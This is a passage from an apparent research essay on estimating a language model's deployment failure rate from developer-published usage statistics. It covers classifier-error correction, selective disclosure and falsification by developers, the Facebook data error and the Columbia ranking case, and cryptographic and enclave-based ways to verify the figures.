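This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct disease rates measured with imperfect tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI graders.

If s is 80%, f is 10% and the true share is 20%, the developer reports 0.8 × 20% + 0.1 × 80% = 24%. An evaluator who labels the test prompts correctly and reweights them to match the reported 24% gets an estimate of 4.09%. The correction recovers the true share, (24% − 10%) / (80% − 10%) = 20%, and reweighting to that share gives 3.84%.

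Running the developer's classifier on the test prompts removes differences in definition but not this error, even if the classifier makes mistakes at the same rates in the test set and in deployment. Half the test prompts are from long conversations, so 18% of those labeled short are actually long, compared with 5% in deployment. When the evaluator weights the test set so that 24% is labeled long, long conversations make up 35% of it. If the mistakes are unrelated to tool use and to failure, the estimate is 4.78%, which is worse than the estimate from accurate labels with no correction. Shared labels are enough only if prompts with the same label fail at the same rate in both places. That may be why crude keyword rules did no harm in the Mandoline test, since the toxicity classifier could have been responding to the same words.

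Published checks suggest that mistakes on this scale are common. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) compared an AI classifier of users' intentions with human labels for 1,600 sessions. The two disagreed on 16.1% of them, mostly where the opening message was short, ambiguous or had several purposes. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) checked a classifier on about 50 conversations per country. It found 78% of the conversations in which users were just expressing something, but only 35% of the conversations it put in that category belonged there, so it applied the label about 2.2 times as often as it should have.

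The correction is weakest for rare categories. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments on scientific papers by whether they made similar points. It correctly labeled 61 of 70 similar pairs and mislabeled 3 of 94 others as similar. With those error rates, a reported share of 30% corrects to 31.9%, but 5% corrects to about 2%, with a standard error of about 2 points from the sampling error in the 94 pairs alone. Any reported share below 3.2% corrects to zero. A classifier with these error rates would be unusable for a type of request that makes up 0.1% of deployment, because the reported share would be 3.3%. If the model failed 10% of such requests, an evaluator who used the reported share without correcting it would estimate that they cause 328 failures per 100,000 inputs instead of 10.

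The correction also magnifies random error. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance grows in proportion to 1/(s − f)², so a classifier with s − f of 0.2 multiplies the sampling error in the reported share by five. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an AI judge for customer transactions that recognized only about 20% of defect patterns. If such a judge reported defects in 10% of cases, the true share could be from 29% to 56%, depending on its false-positive rate. That range is rough, because the 20% is a share of defect patterns, while the formula needs the share of defective turns the judge catches. In one batch the judge reported no defects, which left nothing to correct.

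### Missing traffic, old figures and different units

A perfectly classified figure can still describe the wrong set of inputs. If the developer leaves out part of its traffic,

error in the share = fraction left out × (share in the included part − share in the omitted part).

Suppose the reported 20% for long conversations covers only the consumer chatbot, but 25% of all inputs come from business customers, and 60% of those belong to long conversations. The true share is then 30%, so the error in the reported share is 0.25 × (20% − 60%) = −10 points. If tool use is the same among consumer and business inputs, then by the slope rule the estimate is 0.62 points too low.

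Old figures are off by however much usage has changed since the developer collected them. If the share of long conversations were growing by two percentage points a month, a figure three months old would lower the estimate by 0.06 × 6.2 = 0.37 points. An evaluator with two past releases of the figures can compare them to judge how large this error might be, though a new product feature could make the next change much larger.

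The unit of counting matters too. Counting conversations instead of messages understated long conversations in the earlier example, and counting users can overstate them. Suppose the developer reports that 20% of users had a long conversation last month. Those users send three times as many messages as others, but only a quarter of their messages are in long conversations. The share of messages is then

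(0.2 × 3 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 3 + 0.8) = 10.7%,

and the correct estimate would be 3.26% instead of 3.84%.

Combining labels can also lose information. The study of ChatGPT in four countries gave each conversation the label that most of its messages had. If every conversation contained two coding messages and three about something else, coding would be 40% of messages and 0% of conversations.

### The Facebook data error of 2021

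In 2021 academics discovered that Facebook had given them data that left out about half of its US users. The data, released through the research consortium Social Science One, counted how often people in different demographic groups saw, clicked and shared links. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) used a version with 41.7 million links, which the researchers could work with only on Facebook's servers. Facebook had added random noise to the counts to protect privacy, so the paper gives its totals with confidence intervals.

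Facebook gave US users a score for their political leaning, based on the pages they followed. Users who followed too few political pages had no score, and Facebook accidentally left their activity out of the data it gave researchers. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) attributes more than half of engagement to the missing users. Facebook told the researchers that data from other countries did not appear to be affected, according to The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021).

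Fabio Giglietto, a social media researcher at the University of Urbino, found the error by comparing the data with figures Facebook had published elsewhere, which didn't match. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) identifies the source of those figures as the Widely Viewed Content Report, which covers the platform's most popular posts. By then researchers had been using the faulty data for about two years. Facebook admitted the mistake and apologized on September 10, 2021.

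Smith (2021), in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers*, reports that researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk. Facebook expected the correction to take weeks. Bailey and colleagues had presented their paper two weeks earlier. They added a notice that their results covered only the half of US users who had scores, and that those users' habits might have affected the findings.

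*Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* compared Facebook's data with a representative panel run by Nielsen, an audience measurement company. After the correction, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) repeated their analysis in an addendum. The table shows what people clicked on in December 2018.

| Type of link | Original Facebook data | Corrected Facebook data | Nielsen panel |
|---|---|---|---|
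| Fake news | 10% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Other news | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| Not news | 52% | 57% | 74% |

The missing users clicked on fake news much less often than the others. If they made half of all clicks, the formula for missing traffic gives them a rate of 4%, compared with 10% for the users Facebook included. Leaving them out therefore made Facebook look worse than it was. Allen and colleagues' main finding, that the dataset overstated fake news, still held, but the overstatement fell from a factor of four to a factor of three.

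Most of the remaining error came from a rule that Facebook had documented from the start. To protect privacy, Facebook included only links that users had shared publicly about 100 times or more. Fake news was more likely to pass this threshold than other content with the same number of views. In the fake news figure, this rule accounts for 4.5 points of error and the accidental omission for 3. Anthropic's minimum of 15 observations per task is a much milder filter, but an evaluator should still check whether the model often fails in the categories that a developer drops.

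A fixed threshold can also distort trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examines the same dataset for 46 countries from 2017 to 2021 and finds nearly identical rises and falls in very different countries. The paper attributes them to changes in how Facebook ranked posts, which altered a link's chance of reaching the threshold of 100 shares.

### Matching within a tolerance

A margin of error based only on the noise Facebook added to its totals would have been tiny compared with the error from the missing users. An evaluator therefore has to base tolerances on plausible systematic errors, using differences between releases, between classifiers, or between the developer's figures and outside sources.

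Suppose the evaluator trusts the 30% for tools to within 3 points and the 20% for long conversations to within 5 points. Recomputing the entropy balancing weights at the extremes gives estimates from 3.4% to 4.3%. The slope rule gives nearly the same range with less work, since 0.03 × 4.8 + 0.05 × 6.2 = 0.45 points on either side of 3.84%. Adding the errors assumes both go in the worst direction at once. That is reasonable for two figures whose errors might share a cause, such as missing business traffic, but very cautious for 30 figures with unrelated errors.

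The evaluator shouldn't let the software pick the statistics from within the tolerances. The software would pick the ones that keep the weights closest to equal, which here are 33% and 25%, the upper ends of both tolerances. The result would be the highest estimate, 4.3%, only because the evaluation set has too many prompts of both kinds.

Penalizing weights that miss the developer's figures, instead of requiring an exact match, can cause a larger error of the same sort. Sheng and colleagues consider adding such a penalty to entropy balancing, scaled to the sampling error in the statistics, and show that the estimate can then be biased even when the score is linear and the shift is log-linear. With 1,000 test prompts and figures from 1,000 inputs, the weighted shares in the running example would be about 39% for tools and 32% for long conversations, and the estimate would be 5.2%. Enlarging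 both samples in proportion wouldn't help, because the penalty and the pull toward equal weights would grow together. El-Hay and Yanover's setting of one-millionth largely avoids this error.

It is safer to match the reported figures exactly for the main estimate, then report the lowest and highest values over the whole tolerance. If the joint shares are also unknown, the evaluator can include the tolerances in the linear program for the identified range by replacing each equality with an upper and a lower limit. The range then widens from 3.0%–5.8% to 2.8%–6.7%. At the upper end, every additional long conversation also involves tools, so the failure rate rises by 16 points per unit increase in the share of long conversations, instead of 6.2. An error in that share therefore shifts the upper end over two and a half times as much as it shifts the main estimate.

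## What can a developer gain by choosing or falsifying the statistics?

A developer that wants a low failure estimate and knows the evaluator's method can publish only the true figures that help it, or publish false ones. In the running example, choosing among true figures alone lowers the estimate from the correct 5.1% to 3.84%. An evaluator can remove that gain by reporting the highest failure rate consistent with the published figures. But this protects only against omissions, and a developer that can lie safely gains more under this rule than under entropy balancing.

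### Choosing among true figures

Assume again that 30% of inputs involve tools, 20% belong to long conversations and 15% have both features, so the deployment failure rate is 5.1%. The developer has the full joint table and decides how much of it to share. The evaluator then reports either the entropy balancing estimate or the top of the identified range, which comes from the linear program described earlier.

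| What the developer shares | Entropy balancing estimate | Top of the identified range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5% | 20% |
| Share for tools | 5.7% | 8.8% |
| Share for long conversations | 4.8% | 7.2% |
| Both shares | 3.84% | 5.8% |
| Joint table | 5.1% | 5.1% |

If the evaluator uses entropy balancing, the developer does best by publishing both marginal shares and withholding the joint table. The estimate is then 1.26 points too low, even though every published figure is correct and the developer looks more open than one that publishes only a single marginal share.

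The developer can use the slopes in the previous section to decide which figures to publish. It gains by publishing a share when the evaluation set has too many prompts of a kind on which the model often fails, and by withholding the share when the set has too few. In the earlier example where long conversations made up 80% of deployment, a developer would publish only the share for tools. To make these choices, it needs to know how the model's failure rate varies with each feature, which it can measure on its own logs.

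The right-hand column of the table falls at every step because a true figure rules out some populations but never the real one. The highest failure rate among the remaining populations can therefore stay the same or fall, but not below the true rate. Under this rule, a developer does best by publishing everything. If it could publish only one figure, it would still pick the more flattering one, the share for long conversations, but the result would be 7.2%, which is higher than the true rate.

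The worst-case rule can mislead someone who uses it to choose between products. Suppose a second developer has the same marginal shares and failure rates as the first, but only 6% of its inputs have both features, so its true failure rate is 3.84%. If it publishes only the marginal shares while the first developer publishes its joint table, a buyer comparing worst cases sees 5.8% for the second developer and 5.1% for the first, and picks the first developer's product even though it fails more often.

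Artemov and Prud'homme (2026), in *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games*, study how an opponent can exploit this kind of caution. In their simplest game, a cautious player can go left, for a payoff of 0 or 2, or right, for a payoff of 1 or 3, depending on the opponent's next move. The player compares the minimums and goes right, and the opponent's best reply gives the player 3. If the opponent truthfully commits in advance to the move that gives the player 2 on the left, the minimum there rises to 2, so the player goes left. The opponent gains from this change. The player's guaranteed payoff rises from 1 to 2, but the payoff the player receives falls from 3 to 2.

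### Why silence should count against the developer

An evaluator can also reach the worst case by asking why the developer didn't publish its joint table. Suppose evaluators respond to a missing table with the entropy balancing estimate of 3.84%, which corresponds to a joint share of 6%. Any developer with a joint share below 6% would then publish its table to get a lower figure. The developers that don't publish have joint shares between 6% and 20%. If all values in that range are equally common, their average is 13%, and an evaluator who works this out raises the estimate for these developers to 4.8%.

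Developers with joint shares between 6% and 13% now gain by publishing too. The remaining developers have an average share of 16.5%, which raises the estimated failure rate for a developer that doesn't publish to 5.3%, so more developers publish. This continues until a developer that doesn't publish is assumed to have a joint share of 20% and a failure rate of 5.8%, the top of the range.

Economists call this *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that sellers who can prove the quality of their goods will disclose it, because buyers assume the worst about anything left out. The argument assumes that buyers can check the seller's claims, that they know the seller has the information, and that disclosure costs the seller little. All three assumptions may fail for a language model developer.

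In 1985, Ronald Dye studied what happens when the second assumption fails. Suppose half of all developers have never counted how often tool use and long conversations occur together, and they can't prove that they haven't. A developer with an unfavorable table can pretend to be one of them. If joint shares are again spread evenly between 0% and 20%, the process now stops with every informed developer whose share is above 11.7% staying silent. The right estimate for a silent developer is 4.6%, so the developer in the running example gains about half a point by withholding its table.

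An evaluator can sometimes tell that a developer has the data for statistics it didn't publish. For example, OpenAI labels each sampled message by both topic and purpose, so it could count the combinations that its first data release left out. The omission doesn't establish a motive, because OpenAI may have left them out to protect privacy.

Disclosure can also harm a developer. If publishing the joint table were as bad for a developer as adding half a point to its failure rate, developers with joint shares above 12.9% would stay silent, and the right estimate for them would be 5.3%. The developer in the running example would be among them, because an estimate 0.2 points above its true rate would harm it less than publishing the table.

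In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat both obstacles as one by giving each sender a private cost of disclosure, which is infinite for a sender with no information. They show that a positive cost doesn't always prevent full disclosure. If some senders have extremely bad news, an audience may think so poorly of silence that disclosure is worthwhile despite its cost. They also fitted the model to company managers' earnings forecasts, which contained substantial bad news that simpler models with one fixed cost would rule out. An evaluator therefore shouldn't assume that a developer publishes only favorable information.

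Even when others can check each result a developer reports, the developer may be unable to prove that it has reported them all. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (Lou, 2023) models a sender with this problem. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (Gao, 2022) examines the same problem in large datasets, where a sender can drop observations until the rest look like data from a better state of the world.

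Suppose the developer draws 1,000 real inputs, of which 650 involve neither tools nor long conversations, 150 involve only tools, 50 involve only long conversations and 150 involve both. It deletes the 150 that involve both and publishes a complete joint table for the other 850. The evaluator would calculate a failure rate of 2.5%, and anyone who inspected the 850 records would find that they were all genuine. A more careful developer would keep 12 of the 150 so that tool use and long conversations appeared unrelated, and the evaluator would then calculate 2.7%.

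Gao shows that such attempts fail if the audience knows how much data the sender started with. An evaluator who knew that the sample originally had 1,000 inputs would see that 150 were missing from the first table. If the evaluator treated all 150 as the kind that fails most often, the estimate would return to 5.1%.

### How often people withhold bad news

In experiments, unraveling is usually incomplete. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders in a simple disclosure game revealed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough about what was missing, and senders predicted this accurately on average.

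A developer that publishes some statistics and leaves out others is closer to the senders in *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025). Each sender saw one or two secret numbers from 1 to 5 and chose which, if any, to reveal. Senders earned more when receivers guessed high, and receivers earned more when they guessed accurately. Senders with one number revealed a 1 or a 2 only 16.5% of the time. With two numbers, that rose to 33.4%, because senders expected receivers to be suspicious if they revealed one number and withheld the other.

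The receivers were no more suspicious. In both versions, their average guess for a hidden number was close to 3, the average of all five numbers, although under the theory for one number a hidden number should be a 1. An evaluator who fills in a missing joint share with the entropy balancing solution makes a similar mistake, because the solution does not depend on why the share is missing.

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 414 students that separated hiding evidence from picking the best of it. A sender saw the color of an urn, red or yellow, and several balls drawn from it, each marked with a letter from A to D. Red urns held more As. The sender could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others, and earned more the more strongly the receiver believed that the urn was red.

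When senders could show every ball drawn, they showed only about two thirds of them. When they had 10 or 50 balls to choose from, they showed nearly as many as the rules allowed, but mostly the favorable ones. Receivers who saw a single A put the chance of a red urn at 82% on average when it was the only ball drawn, and at 64% when the sender had picked it from 50. Receivers adjusted too little for this selection. In the sessions with one visible ball, they lowered their guesses for a given letter by about 17 points when the sender picked from 50, while the best response to the senders' actual behavior would have been to lower them by about 26.

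A rule that developers must publish "some usage statistics" would therefore achieve little, because a developer with dozens of figures can comply by publishing the most favorable few. Farina and colleagues point out that mandatory disclosure does little when senders have much more evidence than they can show. An evaluator could avoid this by naming the figures in advance, so that any omission would be visible. Unlike the students, who knew how many balls the sender had to choose from, the evaluator doesn't know how many figures the developer has, which makes its task harder.

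Companies behave in similar ways outside the laboratory. Farina and colleagues cite field studies in which companies disclosed too little about nutrition on food labels and restaurants disclosed too little about their hygiene grades. Another study they cite found that mutual fund companies advertised their better-performing funds. Audiences and companies may improve with experience. Farina and Leccese mention a study of American streetcar companies in the 1890s in which disclosure increased with learning.

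### Facebook's shelved report

On August 18, 2021, Facebook published a report on the content that most Americans saw on its platform between April and June. It ranked the top 20 posts, pages, links and web domains. Bond (2021) reports in *Facebook Reveals Most Viewed Posts To Rebut Claims It's Rife With Disinformation* that the company was releasing such information for the first time, to answer critics who thought misleading and partisan posts dominated the site.

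Two days later, The New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a report for January to March but decided not to publish it. According to WHYY's *Facebook’s most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine*, the report's top link, which nearly 54 million US users saw, was a news article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The article was factual, but several accounts that regularly cast doubt on vaccines had shared it.

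Hendrix (2021), in *Document*, quotes the newspaper's account of internal emails in which executives, including the head of analytics, debated whether the report would cause a public relations problem. Facebook's spokesman said the company had held it back to make "key fixes to the system", and admitted to "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company". Facebook released the report the day after the story appeared.

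Both explanations could be true, and nobody showed that the published report was wrong. Its readers couldn't have applied the unraveling argument, because they had no way of knowing that an earlier report existed. A developer could choose among months in the same way. If its share of long conversations varied between 15% and 25% over a year, publishing only the most favorable month would lower the entropy balancing estimate by about 0.3 points compared with the 20% month. A fixed publication schedule makes this harder, because anyone can see when a month is missing.

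### False figures

If nobody can check the figures and lying carries no penalty, the top of the identified range is no longer a reliable upper bound. The developer could report that no inputs involve tools or belong to long conversations, which would put the top of the range at 2%, well below the true 5.1%. A less obvious lie, understating each share by 10 points to report 20% for tools and 10% for long conversations, would still lower the top of the range to 4.0%.

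A developer gains more from falsifying its statistics under worst-case reporting than under entropy balancing. Understating the share of long conversations by 10 percentage points lowers the top of the worst-case range by 1.6 points, from 5.8% to 4.2%, but lowers the entropy balancing estimate by only 0.62 points. An evaluator should therefore adopt worst-case reporting only if it has some way to check the developer's figures.

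Economists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that bring the sender no direct loss and don't commit the sender to anything. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A developer that always prefers a lower estimate can't convey anything by cheap talk. If some report reliably lowered the estimate, every developer would send it regardless of its traffic, and the evaluator would learn nothing. A rational evaluator would then ignore the report and make the same estimate as they would without any figures.

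The developer can convey some information when its interests partly match the evaluator's. Suppose the evaluator trusts the two marginal shares and considers every failure rate from 3.0% to 5.8% equally likely. The developer wants the evaluator's estimate to be 0.3 percentage points below the true rate, but not much lower than that, because customers would notice the difference. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the developer can then credibly communicate only whether the rate is above or below 5.0%. The evaluator would estimate 5.4% if told it is above and 4.0% if told it is below, the midpoints of the two intervals.

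The boundary has to be at 5.0% because a developer with exactly that rate wants an estimate of 4.7%, which is 0.7 points from the estimate that either message produces. That developer is indifferent between the two messages, and every other developer prefers the true one. Developers with slightly higher rates would be tempted to copy any finer claim, such as "4.6%". If developers wanted an estimate 0.7 points or more below the truth, even the two-part message would stop being credible.

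People in experiments are more honest than this theory predicts. Farina and colleagues note that senders in cheap-talk experiments usually reveal more than they would if they cared only about money, and that receivers trust them too much. In their own experiment, where senders could mislead only by choosing which evidence to show, a minority refused to mislead. When the sender picked three balls from 50, this group made up 17% of senders and earned 51 points a round, compared with 65 for those who picked the best evidence. These were students playing for about $30, so the result is weak evidence of how a company preparing to sell a product would behave.

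### Columbia University and the US News ranking

Columbia University rose from 18th place in the US News ranking of American universities in 1988 to joint second in the 2022 edition. Much of the ranking depends on figures that the universities supply. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* (2022), Michael Thaddeus, a professor of mathematics at Columbia, compared the university's figures with information it had made public elsewhere.

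| Measure | Reported for the ranking | Thaddeus's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At most about 96% |
| Non-medical faculty who work full-time | 96.5% | 74.1% |
| Students per faculty member | 6 | 8 to 11 |

For class sizes, he compiled a spreadsheet of several thousand classes from the university's online directory. He took the figure for full-time faculty from Columbia's filing with the federal government, which listed 1,662 part-time faculty, while the ranking submission listed 173. Most leading universities publish a standard form, the Common Data Set, that would have exposed some of these differences. Columbia prepared two such forms each year but did not publish them.

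Columbia University acknowledged in *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022) that it had used "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees. Its corrected figures were 57% for small classes in fall 2021 and 95.3% for faculty degrees. The class figure was even lower than Thaddeus's estimate, though it covers a later term.

Columbia didn't say that anyone had meant to mislead. All four differences in the table favored the university, which would happen one time in 16 if honest mistakes were independent and equally likely to go either way. That is only weak evidence of intent, and Thaddeus may have started with the figures that looked too good. A university also has more reason to look for errors that hurt it than for errors that help it, and the same would be true of a developer reviewing its own usage statistics. Errors in those statistics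 would affect an evaluator's estimate in much the same way whether or not they were intentional.

Thaddeus also describes an accurate figure that leaves people out. Columbia reported a six-year graduation rate of 96%, which excluded students who had transferred from other colleges, as the ranking's rules allowed. Including them would have lowered the rate to 92% and moved Columbia from 6th place to 26th on that measure. An evaluator's estimate could similarly leave out some of a developer's traffic if the evaluator accepts the developer's usual definition of it, such as consumer conversations only.

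### What might keep a developer honest

The first deterrent to falsifying statistics is the harm that exposure can bring. Columbia announced in June 2022 that it would not submit data that year, and it fell from second place to 18th in the ranking (BestColleges, *Columbia Drops to No. 18 in Latest College Ranking*). The university also agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by students over the figures (Reuters, *Columbia to pay $9 million to settle lawsuit over US News college*, 2025). The settlement covered some 22,000 former students, who would each receive about $273 if all of them applied (TaxProf Blog, 2025).

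Individuals can be liable too. BestColleges' *Columbia Faces Class-Action Lawsuits Amid Rankings Scandal* reports that a former business school dean at Temple University was sentenced to 14 months in prison for wire fraud after he submitted false ranking data. Whether falsifying usage statistics would bring similar penalties depends on the law and on what the developer has promised. The next section covers this question and audits.

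The prospect of later evaluations can deter a developer from lying, even without legal enforcement. Suppose a false figure lowers the top of the range by 1.6 points in one evaluation, and there is a 5% chance that someone exposes it. If that happens, the evaluator ignores the developer's figures and reports 20% instead of 5.8% in every later evaluation. The expected loss is 0.05 × 14.2 = 0.71 points for each later evaluation, so the developer loses more than it gains by lying if it expects at least three more. With a 1% chance of exposure, it would have to expect at least twelve.

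Concern for reputation deters falsification less when exposure is unlikely. Columbia had reported the same ratio of six students per faculty member every year since 2008, and a professor found problems in its data only because the university published its class listings and filed separate figures with the government. Outsiders have much less to compare with a developer's usage statistics. Reputation also does little to prevent selective disclosure, because a developer that omits a true figure can later say that nobody asked for it.

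Some developers will have good reasons to withhold figures, such as protecting users' privacy or keeping business information from competitors. Bertomeu and colleagues also list the expense of collecting and verifying data and the risk of lawsuits. An evaluator who always reports the worst case will overstate the failure rate of a developer that stays silent for these reasons, and can't tell that developer from one with something to hide.

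Publishing both ends of the range, with the developer's stated reason for each gap, is fairer than publishing the top alone. The evaluator can also ask for an upper limit on a proportion instead of the full joint table. In the running example, 75% of long conversations involve tools. If the developer stated only that this proportion was no higher than 80%, the joint share could be at most 16%, and the top of the range would fall from 5.8% to 5.2%. The developer would get most of the benefit of publishing the joint table while revealing much less about its users.

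## How could the statistics be checked without handing over the conversations?

An evaluator can catch a large error without the developer's full logs. For example, about 100 randomly chosen conversations are enough to show that a reported share of 10% is really 20%. Confirming that the logs are complete is harder, and neither cryptography nor special hardware can do it. Checks that need no access are weaker still, because they can expose some false figures but can't confirm that a figure is true.

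### Comparing published figures

Some false figures contradict each other. Suppose a developer reports that 20% of conversations have ten or more user messages and that the average is 2.5. The long conversations add at least 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the average, and the others, with at least one message each, add at least 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the average can't be below 2.8. Either one figure is wrong or the two describe different traffic. Giglietto found Facebook's missing users through a mismatch of this kind. But if a developer invents a whole population and calculates every figure from it, the figures will be consistent.

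An evaluator can also compare new figures with old ones. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) applies this check to auditors who test one model together and share only their counts. Each auditor gives less weight to any other auditor whose new counts don't fit their earlier ones. Even when 49% of the auditors secretly worked for the model's provider, the system never passed a very or moderately unfair model as fair.

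The check works there because honest auditors draw from fixed sets of queries, while dishonest ones must keep changing their numbers to cancel out the honest results. Usage statistics, however, change even when a developer reports them honestly. For example, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations in three months. A developer that understates the share of long conversations by 10 percentage points every month still produces a smooth series. Comparing the statistics over time can therefore catch a developer that starts to misreport, but not one that has always misreported. Biswas and colleagues disregard whatever a provider reports about its system and trust only the answers that auditors collect.

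An evaluator could compare the developer's statistics with public conversation collections such as WildChat, but the users in these collections chose an unusual interface. According to *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), WildChat over-represents power users. If the share of coding conversations in WildChat differed from the share published for ChatGPT, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the published figure was wrong or WildChat's sample was unrepresentative.

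### Histories that users donate

Users can obtain their own conversations and give them to researchers. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes 300 chat histories that people obtained through their right of access under European data protection law. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, who ran the four-country ChatGPT study mentioned earlier, paid 1,252 people for 202,590 conversations and labeled them with OpenAI's and Anthropic's published classifier prompts.

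The topic shares in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's Indian sample were close to OpenAI's global figures, with somewhat more writing and information seeking and less technical help. The share of work-related conversations differed more, at 18.5% compared with the 27% that OpenAI reports worldwide. They attribute this to a young sample with many students. That is plausible, but it also means a panel like this couldn't be used to detect a reported figure that was wrong by 8 points.

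Two thirds of these donors were men, and all did paid online piecework and were willing to sell their chat history. Whether donors differ from other users seems to depend on the product. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) reports that donors and non-donors used ChatGPT about equally, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day, though the comparison included only established users. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), people who donated their Character.AI logs were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer and disclosed more about themselves. The researchers corrected for this by modeling who donates, which requires survey answers from people who refused. Donors can also leave out embarrassing conversations, and panels of individuals contain few business or API users.

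A panel may be most useful for estimating the joint shares that a developer doesn't publish. ChatGPT exports contain every turn and mark the messages that come from tools, so researchers can count how often tool use and long conversations occur together. If three quarters of the donors' long conversations involved tools, the evaluator could multiply that proportion by the developer's 20% for long conversations to get a joint share of 15%. The estimate in the running example would then rise from 3.84% to the correct 5.1%. This works if donors combine the two features the way other users do, even if they use each one more or less often.

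### A random sample from committed logs

With limited access, an evaluator can test the figures directly. The developer first fixes its log with a *cryptographic hash*, a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file that has the same one. The check has four steps:

1. The developer attaches a secret random number to each record so that nobody can guess its contents from its hash. It hashes the records, combines the hashes in pairs until one remains, and publishes that final hash with the number of records.
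2. A public random value that nobody knew at the time of publication, such as a later lottery result, determines which records the evaluator will see.
3. The developer shows those records, with their secret numbers and the other hashes needed to recompute the final one. For a log of a billion records, that takes about 30 hashes per record.
4. The evaluator labels the records and compares the result with the published share.

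A third party bound to secrecy could do the last step on the developer's premises. The number of records depends on the size of error that the evaluator wants to catch. If the developer reports a share p₀ and the true share is p₁, the evaluator needs about

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 1.282 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

records. The factor 1.645 limits false alarms to 5%, and 1.282 gives a 90% chance of catching the error. For a reported 10% and a true 20%,

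n = [(1.645 × 0.3 + 1.282 × 0.4) / 0.1]² ≈ 101.

The formula uses a normal approximation. An exact calculation shows that the evaluator meets both targets with 110 records by raising the alarm if 17 or more belong to long conversations.

A check like this would reduce the incentive to misreport. If the chance of exposure in the previous section's example were 90% instead of 5%, the expected loss in a single later evaluation would be 0.9 × 14.2 = 12.8 points, more than the 1.6 points gained by lying.

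The draw must be random because a developer that chose the records would choose flattering ones. It must also come after the commitment, or the developer could alter the records the evaluator would see. Published protocols often neglect this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examines nine earlier schemes for certifying models cryptographically. Most either don't state when the developer learns the audit data or assume that its model or training data can be trusted.

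The log must be complete because the hash proves only that the records haven't changed since the commitment, not that the developer included them all. If the developer deleted every input with both features before computing the hash, as in the previous section's example, the sample would match the developer's false figures.

People who donate their conversation histories could check whether their own conversations are in the committed log. If the developer had deleted 15% of all inputs and the donated ones were typical, checking 20 of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one missing. Donors should request their exports only after the commitment, since an earlier request would tell the developer whose records to keep. Invented records are harder to find this way. But to lower the share of long conversations from 20% to 10%, a developer would have to add as many fake short records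 as it has real records of any length. The doubled total might conflict with its billing records or with the traffic it reports to investors.

### Proofs and secure hardware

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A developer could prove that exactly 20% of the records in its committed log belong to long conversations without showing the evaluator any of them. *Natural-Language Zero-Knowledge Verification via Skeptical MCP Tools* (2026) reports that researchers have applied such proofs to clinical trials and genetic studies, and warns that fabricated user identifiers can tie a proof to the wrong dataset. The proof shows that the percentage was calculated correctly from the log, but not that the log's records are real or complete.

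A count of turns is easy to prove, but a topic label is harder because it requires running a language model on each conversation. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) reports that full zero-knowledge proofs are several orders of magnitude slower than running a model normally. Labels that need human judgment are harder still, because the proof can cover only a fixed computation. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) addresses checks that rely on outside resources such as human judgment, and cites earlier results that limit how far anyone can shorten these checks, even without a privacy requirement.

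*Secure enclaves* are much faster. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. In the tests that *Show Me You Comply* cites, computation in an enclave took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation. But the evaluator has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Google already uses enclaves to collect usage statistics. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which users' devices encrypt their data before uploading it. A key service, which also runs in an enclave, releases the decryption keys only to approved programs. An approved program can use a language model to summarize or classify each upload, but only totals with added noise leave the enclave. The programs' fingerprints are listed in a public register and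 their source code is open, so outsiders can check which programs are allowed to process the data.

The system protects users from the operator, but it leaves an evaluator exposed to false totals in three ways. First, the approved settings fix how much noise the program adds but not exactly how it processes each upload, so an operator could change the classifier's instructions without breaking the privacy guarantee. An evaluator would have to insist that those instructions be fixed too. Second, the operator could submit fake inputs. The added noise would still protect real users, but the fakes would distort the shares. Third, Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that the length of an encrypted upload remains visible. An operator that wanted fewer long conversations in the statistics might be able to drop them without reading them.

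### Spot-checking the developer's own labels

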